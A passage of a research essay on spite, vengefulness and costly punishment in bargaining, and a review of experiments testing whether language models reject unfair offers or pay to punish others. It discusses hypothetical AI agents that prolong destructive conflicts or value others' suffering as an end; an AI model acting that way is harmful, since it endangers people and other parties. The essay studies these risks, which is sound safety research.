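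Clifton argues that spite aggravates two other causes of conflict in the same way. One is the inability to make binding promises. A country may attack a neighbour that is about to become stronger, because the neighbour can't credibly commit to staying weak or to paying compensation. In the model, suppose A's chance of winning will soon fall from 0.50 to 0.42, and the two sides always settle in the middle of the range. Without spite, A waits, because waiting gives it a share of 0.42, while attacking now is worth as much to it as a share of 0.40. If A has a σ of 0.5, it attacks, because attacking now is worth as much as a share of 0.47, while waiting gives it about 0.45.

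The other cause is incompatible commitments, where each side commits to a demand before knowing the other's. If two payoff-maximizers each insist on 0.05 more than their minimum, their demands add up to 0.90 and they can settle. If both have a σ of 0.5, the same margin brings the total to 1.03, and no division satisfies both. Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish indefinitely than accept anything but their preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences behave as if they had made incompatible commitments.

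Advanced AI systems might be much better than people at removing this uncertainty. Clifton suggests that they could let their opponents inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor that carries out a treaty. But he also gives reasons why this might not always happen. Building more transparent systems might take more time than a developer in a race can spare, early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another, and some systems might be too complex for anyone to verify. Partial progress could even make things worse, since agents whose threats are more credible may make more of them. Inspection also wouldn't help when the range is empty, because the two sides would only learn that no deal is acceptable to both.

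### Spite that changes how hard agents fight

So far the costs of fighting have been fixed. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) lets each side choose how much to spend on the fight. Each pair of players has a prize of 1 and a given peaceful division of it, which they can accept or refuse but can't renegotiate. If they fight, a player's chance of winning depends on its strength and its share of the total spending.

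Konrad and Morath then ask which strategies are evolutionarily stable, meaning that no player who deviates can earn more than the others. In a small population, a player can get ahead by reducing a rival's payoff as well as by raising its own. With n players in total, this is equivalent to a spite weight of 1/(n − 1) towards the rival. The table gives their results for two equally strong players.

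| Players in the population | Implied σ | Smallest share accepted | Spending by each side in a fight | Average payoff from a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff-maximizers, any number | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

With only two players, each spends half the prize's value on the fight, so together they use up all of it. A fighter ends with nothing on average, but still refuses a peaceful 0.49 of the prize because its rival would get 0.51. The only split both accept is an equal one or, if one player is stronger, one that matches each side's chance of winning.

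This supports the claims that spite makes conflict both likelier and more destructive, but some of the fighting in Konrad and Morath's model occurs because they fix the peaceful division in advance. Players who could make offers might move to a division inside the range. In *Bargaining with incomplete information*, Konrad and Morath (2016) study a later model with offers and private information. They find that proposers sometimes offer more than payoff-maximizers would be offered, but responders also reject offers that would leave them better off, and deals become less likely overall. An observer could easily mistake these refusals for a wish to punish selfish proposers, although the players in the model are only trying to do better than their rivals.

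In *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017), players whose preferences make them tougher than their material interests justify get better bargains but also fight more wasteful conflicts. Because those who do well reproduce more, biased preferences spread, and they inevitably lead to some conflict. Selection for toughness may have a limit, since *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (2004) describes a class of bargaining procedures under which populations end up moderately tough. Even moderate toughness can be wasteful, because selection favours whatever benefits the individual bargainer, and the other side bears part of the loss from each failed bargain. These results are all theoretical, and they apply to AI systems only if something in training or deployment rewards doing better than others.

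### When harming no longer gains anything

Spite also affects when a fight ends. Suppose B has won the prize, and A can still spend 1 unit to remove 3 from B, the usual rate in punishment experiments. A gives up 1 unit and values B's loss at 3σ, so it keeps harming B whenever σ is above 1/3. This holds even if A can't recover the prize, will never meet B again and has no audience to impress. If A has 10 units left and B has 30, A spends all 10 and leaves both with nothing when σ is 0.4, but spends nothing when σ is 0.3.

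The threshold depends on how much damage an agent can do for each unit it gives up. If giving up 1 unit removes 10 from the other side, any σ above 1/10 is enough. An agent with a σ of 0.2 seems only mildly spiteful in an ultimatum game, where it refuses offers below about 17 percent, but it could be very destructive if it could cause great harm at little loss to itself.

An agent that punishes only instrumentally stops much earlier than a spiteful one. It will spend 1 unit to protect 2 units of future income. Once the opponent has backed down, or there is no future income left to protect, further punishment is only a loss. But the previous section's argument for commitment depends on agents without that restraint, and those agents can keep a fight going for no gain.

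Using a constant σ in this calculation probably exaggerates how far most vengeful people would go. According to a review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), which Macé and colleagues quote, people deciding how severely to punish give more weight to whether the punishment matches the offence than to whether it deters future harm. Someone who wants to get even therefore has a reason to stop that an agent with a constant σ lacks. But Macé and colleagues also point out that people sometimes take disproportionate revenge, and that various belief systems have included eternal torment for sinners.

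### Whether fear of a ruinous fight prevents it

A defender of spite can reply that nobody will start a fight with an agent like this, and the model partly supports that reply. Suppose two agents each have a σ of 0.5, and after one of them wins the prize, each gives up another 0.1 to reduce the other's payoff by 0.3. A fight then lowers each side's payoff by a total of 0.5 instead of 0.1. The bargaining range runs from 0.33 to 0.67, wider than the 0.20 for two payoff-maximizers who stop fighting once the prize is decided. Although both agents are spiteful, each has so much to lose from a fight that it will accept a much worse settlement.

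The fights that do occur are also five times as destructive, with a combined loss of 1 unit instead of 0.2. So fear reduces the expected damage only if it makes fights less than a fifth as common. The caveat from Macé and colleagues matters here because spite could raise or lower the expected damage, depending on how strongly opponents respond to it.

The reply works only if each side knows how the other will behave once they fight. Suppose each agent foresees the damage it will do but not the damage it will suffer. Each then expects to lose 0.2 while the other loses 0.4, and refuses any share below 0.50. The range of splits both would accept shrinks to a single point, and a small misjudgement by either side is enough to start the fight. An opponent that doesn't know about an agent's spite has no reason to be careful, but the spite still affects that agent's own demands.

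The agents must also care more about their own losses than about each other's. If σ_A σ_B is above 1, no settlement satisfies both sides, and raising the costs of fighting widens the gap between their demands. Clifton thinks the extreme case, an agent that acts purely to minimize another's utility, is quite unlikely. Even with milder spite, fear can't prevent a fight that starts by accident or through a misread signal. Fear may cause a fight if striking first would disarm the opponent, since each side then has a reason to attack first.

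The argument from mutual fear also assumes that settling ends the harm. This is plausible for a vengeful agent, because its opponent can avoid provoking it. But an agent with generalized spite and a σ above 1/3 would give up 1 unit to remove 3 from its opponent even in peacetime. The opponent therefore gains little by making concessions unless the settlement also removes the opportunity to do this. Mutual fear is thus a better defence of vengefulness than of generalized spite, and even for vengefulness it requires the agents to agree on what counts as a wrong.

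Fear also doesn't protect victims who can't fight back. Macé and colleagues raise a separate worry about agents that value harming others as an end. Such an agent might deliberately create suffering without any dispute over resources, and its victims might have nothing to bargain with. Macé and colleagues think destructive conflict between AI systems greatly reduces the value of the future mainly when at least one system is reasonably well aligned, since otherwise the winner might ignore human preferences anyway. But an AI system that wants others to suffer could make the outcome much worse even if no aligned system were involved.

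## Whether language models reject unfair offers

Both cases assume that a learned agent might refuse a bad deal even when refusing leaves it worse off. Large language models learn to continue text from a large body of human writing. Developers don't program a rejection threshold into them, so if a model has one, it comes from that writing or from later training. The ultimatum game is the simplest test for such a threshold.

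### Simulated people

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tested whether language models could reproduce famous experiments, including the ultimatum game. In one prompt, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4, and the text stops where Ms. Huang decides. They compared the probabilities the model gave to "accept" and "reject" for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, with 10,000 pairs of names.

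The largest of the five models closely matched the human pattern. It almost always predicted acceptance for offers of half or more, and rarely for offers of $0 or $1. The smaller models' predictions did not depend on the size of the offer. Names also affected the predictions. At an offer of $2, the largest model's average predicted chance of acceptance was 60 percent when a man was answering a woman and 20 percent when a woman was answering a man.

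This shows that the largest model could predict what people do, not that it would refuse unfair offers itself. A model might predict Ms. Huang's refusals perfectly and still accept any offer when it bargains for a user. The model might also have remembered the results from its training, since Aher and colleagues say that the models had almost certainly seen descriptions of these experiments. They wrote new material for three of their four studies, but not for the ultimatum game.

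A language model's predictions can become behaviour if someone trains an agent on them. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to impersonate either "a human called Jerry" or a Jerry who cares a lot about fairness. They collected ten answers for each offer out of $10 and trained a small neural network to copy them. The network trained on the ordinary Jerry's answers rejected offers below 20 percent, and the one trained on the fair Jerry's answers rejected unequal splits. Another network, which learned by trial and error and was rewarded only with money, accepted every offer. These agents had a rejection threshold only when their training data contained one, and the threshold depended on a single sentence in GPT-4's prompt.

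### Twelve models and nine offers

An experimenter can test whether a model is acting on a preference or a memory by changing the payoffs so that the two lead to different choices. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this with twelve open-weight models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. The models played the responder and received offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 out of 100 points, with twenty games for each offer. Rejecting an offer paid nothing in one version, as usual, and paid the responder 40 points in the other.

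When rejecting pays 40, a model that maximizes its payoff rejects every offer up to 37, accepts 45 and 50, and is indifferent at 40. A model that repeats the human result would still reject offers below about 30 and accept the rest, so the two differ only for offers between 30 and 40. In Bin Tareaf's original design, each model also played the proposer, and seven of the nine models he could assess never made an offer in that range. The fixed list solved this problem by including offers in that range.

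The table shows what happened to each model's threshold when rejecting began to pay 40.

| Change in the threshold | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to where the payoffs put it | R1-Distill |
| Moved part of the way | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Moved the wrong way | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral (50 to 45) |
| Did not move | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5, Gemma-2 |
| Appeared only under the new payoffs, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
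| No threshold under the new payoffs | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama-3.1 |

R1-Distill was the only one of the twelve models trained to reason in writing before answering. It rejected offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95 percent of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Its choices matched the payoffs 98 percent of the time, compared with a median of 61 percent for all twelve models.

The models failed in different ways. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, so it took 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing. Phi-3 and Llama-3.1 rejected too rarely and too erratically to have a threshold. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 rejected nearly every offer under the normal rules. It isn't clear why Qwen2.5-7B, with a reported threshold of 40, counts as falling short, since a refusal was worth exactly 40. The offers were widely spaced, though, and the model may still have rejected many offers of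 40.

Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorized boundary. Under the new payoffs, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting them would have earned it 7 and 3 more points. That boundary is close to people's usual threshold of around a third. The explanation is plausible, but a memorized threshold should also appear in the familiar version of the game, where Qwen3-32B had none. The model could also have worked out the new payoffs only roughly and set the boundary too low.

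### What an average rejection rate conceals

Many experiments report only how often a model rejects offers. Six imaginary responders who face Bin Tareaf's nine offers illustrate what this leaves out. In this example, a rejection always leaves the proposer with nothing, even when it pays the responder 40.

The formulas from the first section need a small change for the new payoffs. Rejecting is now worth 40 to a spiteful responder, so she accepts an offer s when

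s ≥ (40 + 100σ)/(1 + σ)

An inequity-averse responder who rejects ends up 40 points ahead, which she values at 40(1 − β). For offers up to an equal split, she accepts when

s ≥ (40(1 − β) + 100α)/(1 + 2α)

| Responder | Accepts from, normal rules | Offers rejected | Accepts from, when rejecting pays 40 | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff-maximizer | any offer | 0 of 9 | 40 | 6 of 9 |
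| Inequity aversion, α = 0.75 and β = 0.25 | 30 | 3 of 9 | 42 | 7 of 9 |
| Generalized spite, σ = 3/7 | 30 | 3 of 9 | 58 | 9 of 9 |
| Vengefulness towards offers under 30 | 30 | 3 of 9 | 40 | 6 of 9 |
| Repeats the human result from memory | 30 | 3 of 9 | 30 | 3 of 9 |
| Rejects a third of offers at random | no threshold | about 3 of 9 | no threshold | about 3 of 9 |

Under the normal rules, five of the six responders reject a third of the offers, so the average rejection rate can't distinguish a responder that wants the proposer to lose from one that ignores the offer entirely. Changing the payoffs helps, but the average still isn't enough to tell all the responders apart. The one that answers from memory and the one that refuses at random both reject 3 of 9 offers again, and a model that rejected two-thirds of offers at random would match the payoff-maximizer. As with people, the average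 also depends on which offers the responder sees.

A score for following the payoffs has a similar flaw. When rejecting pays 40, a model that rejected every offer, whatever its size, would make the profitable choice for six of the nine offers. Its score of 67 percent would be higher than the median of Bin Tareaf's twelve models.

The new payoffs also test for spite much better than the original game does. If the offer is 40 and rejecting also gives the responder 40, the responder can destroy the proposer's 60 points without giving up anything. Even a very small σ would lead it to reject, but R1-Distill accepted. This is good evidence that R1-Distill had no generalized spite in this setting. Its choices don't show a readiness to punish either, because a payoff-maximizer could make the same ones.

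Gemma-2's refusals of equal splits probably reflect something about the prompt and not a wish to harm the proposer. Under the normal rules, a responder who rejects equal splits out of spite needs a σ above 1. Such a player would always defect in Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting hurts the other player and earns the defector more in any single round, whatever the other does. But Gemma-2 cooperated in every round.

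Bin Tareaf concludes that a threshold is evidence of anything like a preference over outcomes only if it moves with the incentive, and that one model in twelve has such a threshold. The threshold should move, but the count assumes that a model with preferences would move it to the point that maximizes its payoff. A responder with an α and a β of 0.5 would have a threshold of 25 under the normal rules and 35 when rejecting pays 40. Qwen3-14B's move from 25 to 33 fits this quite well, and as a proposer it always offered half, as a model that strongly dislikes being ahead would. Two thresholds are weak evidence of a motive, but moving "part of the way" may be exactly what a model that cares about equality would do.

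Two models accepted lower offers when rejecting earned them a reward. None of the motives (spite, inequity aversion or self-interest) explains this, because such a reward should never make a responder more willing to accept.

### Thresholds that a prompt can move

Most other experiments keep the normal payoffs. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compares GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models with human players and finds that all but DeepSeek were willing to accept lower offers than people were. This leniency may not extend to other games, since the models in *Outraged AI* (2025) punished unfair splits as bystanders more often than people did.

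Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, tried to measure aversion to unequal splits directly. They ran Gemma-7B 100 times in each configuration, with whole-unit offers from pools of 2 to 10 units, and it accepted nearly any positive offer. From these responses they estimated an α (aversion to receiving less than the other player) of 0.454, lower than the human range of 0.6 to 1.0 that they cite. From its offers as proposer, they estimated a β (aversion to receiving more) of 0.542, higher than the cited human range of 0.2 to 0.3.

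The estimate of α is hard to reconcile with what Gemma-7B did. An α of 0.454 implies a threshold of about 24 percent, so the model should have rejected 1 or 2 units out of 10. Accepting 1 out of 10 shows only that α is at most 0.125, and it could be zero. The estimate of β has a different problem, because a proposer may offer nearly half for fear that the responder will reject a lower offer. The safer conclusion is that Gemma-7B hardly ever punished low offers. The later Gemma-2 rejected nearly every offer in Bin Tareaf's experiment, so a model's family is a poor guide to its threshold.

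Changing the prompt can move the acceptance threshold as far as changing the model. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) ran 40 copies of Llama-3.3-70B in each condition, with offers from 10 to 100 out of 100 tokens. Without further instructions, the copies began to accept once offers exceeded about 30, close to the human figure. When the prompt described the agent as altruistic, they accepted even the lowest offer, 10. Fan and colleagues also put six example decisions with written reasoning before the question. Changing how many of the six accepted moved the threshold more gradually, between roughly 10 and 40.

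They also moved the threshold without changing the prompt. They found a direction in the model's activations that separated accepted from rejected offers, and added or subtracted it to set thresholds between 30 and 60. They call this direction altruism, which is questionable. A responder who accepts 10 tokens may care about the proposer or may just want the tokens, and the ultimatum game doesn't distinguish these motives.

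Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, induced emotions in Qwen3-4B, either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by altering the model's activations. Sadness and disgust made it reject more unfair offers, as they do in people. When the prompt described the emotion, however, the model tended to reason calmly about how someone with that feeling ought to choose, then chose that way. This looks more like following an instruction to play a role than like anger that overrides self-interest. Across all the tests, the effects were more stable in structured choices than in judgements about short stories, which Tak and colleagues had modified to make memorized answers less useful. Familiarity with the famous experiments could explain some of that difference.

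Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, assigned greedy, fair or selfless outlooks to six models and ran 2,700 games over $10. Two fair players always reached a deal, and two greedy players did so 93.7 percent of the time. The greedy and selfless agents behaved less extremely than their roles required, which Yadav and colleagues suggest is because training on human preferences had made the models more moderate. The study is a weak test of costly refusal, though, because the players had up to five rounds. A responder who rejected the first offer usually got another, and only a refusal in the last round left both players with nothing.

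### Whether reasoning makes models accept more

If R1-Distill is typical, models that reason before answering will follow the payoffs more closely. Tak and colleagues found further support for this when they tested whether models satisfied the basic axioms of rational choice, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. Models satisfied these axioms more consistently with reasoning mode on, and when the task didn't specify a goal, they tended to maximize expected gains.

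A model that maximizes its own payoff in a one-off ultimatum game accepts every positive offer. If better reasoning makes models do this, it could remove the rejection threshold that the case for commitment depends on, unless the model cares about something besides its own payoff or expects others to learn of its refusals. This is an inference from results on gambles and other choices, since Tak and colleagues didn't compare rejection rates with reasoning on and off.

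Direct evidence on the effect of reasoning training is weaker. Yadav and colleagues tested two reasoning models, o3-mini and a 32-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1. Both tied with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which have no reasoning training, for the highest rate of agreement. The two Llama models agreed less often. Differences between model families may explain these results as well as reasoning does. The study is also a poor test of whether a model will give up money, because the offers were repeated.

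Bin Tareaf's result also rests on one small reasoning model, which completed only part of his wider set of experiments. He switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models, so no model played both with and without it. Running the nine offers on Qwen3-14B in both modes would take little compute and would test whether reasoning itself changes the threshold.

### What would show a stable disposition

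A limited search found no results for the 2026 frontier models as responders. Bin Tareaf says his experiment doesn't establish how frontier models behave, and the commercial models that Yadav and colleagues used are considerably older. So it is unknown whether the most capable current systems would refuse an offer of 20 out of 100, or why.

A convincing test would use a list of offers like Bin Tareaf's and vary the payment for rejecting, perhaps from 0 to 20 to 40. A model whose choices depend on outcomes should raise its threshold each time the payment rises, and the size of the increase should help identify the motive. With a payment of 40, a responder with a σ above 0.2 would reject even an equal split, whereas an inequity-averse one would accept it. The experimenter should also describe the game in unfamiliar terms, because a model can recall the textbook result only if something in the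 prompt cues it. Asking a model whether it recognizes the game is no substitute, because when Bin Tareaf tried this, the answers didn't predict how the models behaved.

The threshold should also stay the same when the prompt is reworded without changing the rules. There is reason to doubt that it would, because listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. Bin Tareaf's fixed list varied the payoffs for responders, but he didn't repeat it with reworded prompts. Experimenters should also vary how they ask for the threshold. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models for a minimum acceptable offer in advance, which is the strategy method that raises rejection rates among people.

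An instruction to be altruistic is a different kind of change, because an agent that accepts an offer of 10 after reading it may be doing what its user wants. The agent could still have a stable threshold when the user gives no such instruction. But an opponent who knows only which model it faces can't infer the agent's threshold, because the user's instructions may have changed it.

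## Whether language models pay to punish

Unlike the ultimatum game, games that put a separate price on punishment can show how much a model would give up to punish someone. Several research groups have run such games on language models since 2025, but the results are confusing because the same model may punish nearly every offender in one game and almost nobody in another.

### Bystanders who punish the slightest inequality

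*Outraged AI* describes the largest of these experiments, a version of the third-party punishment game. One player divides 30 points with another, who has no say. The split ranges from 15:15 to 20:10 in the divider's favour. An observer with 10 points can leave the split alone or pay to reduce the divider's points to zero. The other player's points stay the same either way. The price varies from 0 to 9 points, and each observer faces all 60 combinations of split and price, with new players every time.

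The experimenters compared 1,159 people with 4,068 model agents. These agents came from only four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). Each model played 1,017 times, each time with a different human player's age, gender and personality scores in its prompt. The result is therefore precise for those four models but much weaker evidence about language models in general.

All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models generally accepted equal splits, but their rate of punishment jumped at 16:14 and stayed high through 20:10.

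Inequity aversion doesn't explain this jump. Taking all the divider's points after a 16:14 split widens the gap between the players from 2 points to 14. Even after a 20:10 split, the gap is 10 points both before and after the punishment, so punishing never made the two players more equal. Disliking having less than the divider doesn't explain the jump either, because an observer with 10 points is also behind at 15:15. Generalized spite fits no better, because an observer who just wanted others to lose would also have punished equal splits, at least when punishing was free. The models behaved more as if any unequal split were a wrong that deserved punishment, which is closer to vengefulness or to a learned rule.

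The experimenters also estimated how the price of punishing affected each observer's decision to punish. On their scale, zero means no effect and a negative number means that a higher price discouraged punishment. People scored −0.29, o3-mini −0.23, DeepSeek-R1 −0.18 and DeepSeek-V3 −0.09. The price therefore discouraged the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, more than the other two models, but less than it discouraged people. GPT-3.5 scored +0.14, so it punished more as the price rose. No motive in the first section would produce that. GPT-3.5 may have taken a higher price as a sign that the situation called for punishment, or it may not have understood the game.

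Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, ran a very similar task with five models and 54 people. They conclude that the models respond systematically to the degree of unfairness and the price of punishing. This is compatible with *Outraged AI*, since a model can respond to the price but less than people do.

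### Why the price matters to both sides

A punisher that ignores the cost of punishing is useful to anyone who wants to deter exploitation. In this game, a divider who keeps 16 points instead of 15 gains 1 and risks losing all 16, so he does better to share equally if he thinks the chance of punishment is above one in sixteen. If he keeps 20, the threshold is one in four. Even observers who often let offenders off might therefore deter him.

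Indifference to the price of punishing matters more when an offender can raise that price, for example by becoming harder to reach or by threatening to hit back. An offender who can raise the price to 4 can deter an observer who stops punishing above 3, but not one who punishes at any price.

The same trait removes the main limit on a conflict, since an agent that weighs its own losses will at some point decide that further harm isn't worth it. An observer that gives up 9 points to take 16 from the divider has a spite weight (σ) of at least 0.56 towards him at that moment. At the usual rate of 1 unit for every 3 removed, an agent with that σ would keep harming a beaten opponent until it ran out of units, as in the earlier example of a fight that no longer had a prize. The models' low threshold for punishment makes this worse, because they punished departures of just one point from an equal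 split. Two agents with slightly different ideas of what counts as equal could each see the other as the offender.

However, the prices in this experiment were too low to show that a model would punish regardless of price. Even at a price of 9, the observer gave up less than 0.6 points for each point the divider lost. An agent whose σ rose to 0.6 after every unequal split would have punished at every price on the list, but it would not punish at a price above 0.6 times the divider's loss. That limit is just under 10 points after a 16:14 split and 12 points after a 20:10 split. Experimenters would have to charge more than this to distinguish such an agent from one that ignores the price.

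### What happens when a prompt asks about feelings

Before deciding, each observer in the main experiment rated how pleasant and how intense its feelings about the split were, using two numbers between −100 and 100. When the experimenters repeated the task without this step, observers punished less. Reporting feelings increased punishment more in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people. Among people, solving a maths problem on the grid used to report feelings didn't have this effect, so the increase wasn't caused simply by giving two numbers.

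*Outraged AI* presents this as causal evidence that the models use something like emotion to decide. Two simpler explanations don't require the model to have felt anything before it answered. A model that has just written down a strongly negative feeling has that text in its context when it chooses, and punishing fits the text better than accepting does. The question also suggests that the split is something to be upset about.

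The experiment shows that adding a question about a model's feelings can make it considerably more punitive. The high rates in the main experiment therefore partly reflect its design, and a model that isn't asked would probably punish less. As punishing became more expensive, people's feelings influenced their decisions less, while the reported feelings of the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 influenced theirs more.

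### Whether reasoning reduces punishment

Reasoning might make models punish less if it makes them give more weight to what they lose by punishing. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this by comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models from four developers, with 100 trials of each game.

In the direct version, the prompt tells the model that it gave a partner 50 points, which were doubled in the transfer, and that the partner returned nothing. In the third-party version, the prompt tells the model that participant B took points from participant C, so that C lost 50 and B gained 30. In both versions, the model can spend 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. A payoff-maximizer would never do this, but an agent with a σ above 0.2 towards the offender would.

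OpenAI's reasoning model o1 punished less often than GPT-4o, both as a victim (4 trials compared with 13) and as a bystander (59 compared with 98). Google's models showed the same pattern, with drops from 100 to 74 and from 100 to 81. DeepSeek's R1 punished less often than V3 as a victim (79 compared with 90) but more often as a bystander (100 compared with 95). Claude 3.7 Sonnet also punished less as a victim and more as a bystander when it used extended thinking.

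Li and Shirado write in their abstract that reasoning models reduce norm enforcement, but their results support this only for direct punishment. When the models were bystanders, reasoning reduced punishment in two of the four model families and increased it in the other two. The Claude comparison probably isolates the effect of reasoning best, because the same model played with and without thinking, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may differ in much more than reasoning. As a responder in their ultimatum game, DeepSeek-R1 demanded about 22 points out of 100, while V3 demanded about 10, which is another reason to doubt that reasoning always makes a model more accommodating.

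GPT-4o punished almost every offender as a bystander but rarely as a victim, whereas people who had suffered the harm punished more heavily than bystanders. This difference seems to count against anything like personal anger in GPT-4o, but the offences also differed. The partner in the direct game only failed to return a gift, while B took something from C, so GPT-4o may have been responding to the difference between harming and not helping. An experiment that used the same offence in both roles would test this.

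DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in 100 trials of a prisoner's dilemma or in 100 trials of a public goods game, yet it punished B every time. Some people who reject unfair offers are also unwilling to share when they have the choice, as the earlier section on human experiments described. A model's readiness to punish is therefore a poor guide to whether it will treat others fairly.

These results mostly agree with those in *Outraged AI* where the two overlap. In both, DeepSeek-R1 punishes severely as a bystander, and a reasoning model from OpenAI is the mildest or close to it. Their findings about reasoning in general are also compatible, because how often a model punishes is different from how sensitive it is to the cost. A model could punish constantly when the price is low and never when it is high. Li and Shirado used a single price, so their results can't show whether reasoning made the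 models weigh it more carefully.

### When models can reward instead

Both of those experiments gave a bystander only two options, to punish or to do nothing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models more options. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, and in each round every copy chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Players received 20 tokens, and the experimenters multiplied each group's pooled contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members.

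Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. The game scrambled the players' labels every round so that nobody could build a personal reputation. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment with the same structure (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006).

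| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments for every 100 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 166 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | almost 100% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70% | 88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 8 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 60 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly every offender as bystanders in Li and Shirado's game, but here they used almost nothing but rewards. At least two features of the design could explain the difference. The first is that a model can now respond to others' behaviour without harming anyone. A reward moves a token from one player to another, while a token of punishment destroys 4 tokens in total.

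There was also much less free riding to punish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define a free rider as a player who contributes 5 tokens or fewer, and the groups of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama contained none. A low ratio of punishments to rewards could mean that a model tends not to punish or that few players were free riding. To distinguish the two, one would need to know how often a model punishes the free riders it meets.

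The evidence from the reasoning models is inconclusive. Contributions were small enough to count as free riding 69 percent of the time in the o1-mini groups and 30 percent of the time in the high-effort o3-mini groups. Both models punished relatively often, as one would expect if models punish when they have a reason to. But o1-preview free rode about half the time and gave out only 8 punishments for every 100 rewards. The figures for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each come from a single run because of the expense.

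Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, and the models' contributions support this. The evidence on punishment is less clear. The reasoning models were generally less likely to join the group with sanctions, though o3-mini at medium effort always joined. Once in the group, most of them used a larger proportion of punishments than the non-reasoning models did. Joining is also weak evidence that a model is willing to punish, since a player can join for the rewards, or because it expects other members to contribute more, and never punish anyone.

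### Punishment that did not raise contributions

The argument for costly punishment in public goods games depends on its effect on contributions. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for this effect in six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The paper is a single-author working draft, and the models are small. The models played ten rounds of the four-player version described in the first section, and each player could assign every other player up to 10 punishment points at the usual rate.

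The punishment stage raised people's final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to about 15, but slightly lowered those of the Qwen models at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished players more for contributing more, by roughly half a point for each additional token. The largest model tended to punish low contributors more, and the remaining two punished high and low contributors about equally.

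Punishing high contributors resembles antisocial punishment among people, which often seems to be free riders taking revenge for being punished. Teo checked for revenge by correlating the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlation was close to zero at every model size, between −0.13 and 0.12. He adds that where the tendency to punish high contributors was strongest, it was already present in the first round, before any agent had been punished. This is true of the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models. The 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors in the first round but high contributors overall, so its behaviour must have changed later for some reason other than revenge.

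A simpler explanation for the lack of revenge may be that the agents didn't know they had been punished. The prompt for the punishment stage lists what everyone contributed in the current round, but not whether anybody punished the agent in the previous one. The prompts for the contribution stage don't mention punishment either. If Teo has printed every prompt in full, as he says, then an agent choosing its contribution didn't know that others could punish it. At most, it could have noticed that it had earned less than the rules implied.

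This matters because the threat of punishment alone raised human contributions, and players who don't know about a threat can't respond to it. So Teo's result is weak evidence that the threat doesn't work on language models, and it provides very little evidence about whether they are vengeful.

Teo's results on targeting are harder to dismiss, since the agents did see the contributions when they decided whom to punish. But the direction of the targeting differed between model sizes, its strength changed a good deal with the wording of the prompt, and Teo wants the result replicated before anyone relies on it. His program also counted the answers that gave no readable number as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than he recorded.

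### Giving up points to lower a rival's score

Generalized spite needs no offence, whereas all the punishment so far followed one, or at least a contribution that the punisher could judge. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing for generalized spite by letting eight models choose how many points they and a rival model would receive in what the prompt described as a 100-point evaluation. After an initial choice, each model was told whether it was ahead or behind, and then what its rival had supposedly chosen. It could change its answer each time.

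The table shows one of the three sets of options. The last column follows from the spite formula in the first section, in which an agent values an outcome as its own points minus σ times the rival's points.

| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Best choice for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | σ below 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | σ between 0.2 and 1 |
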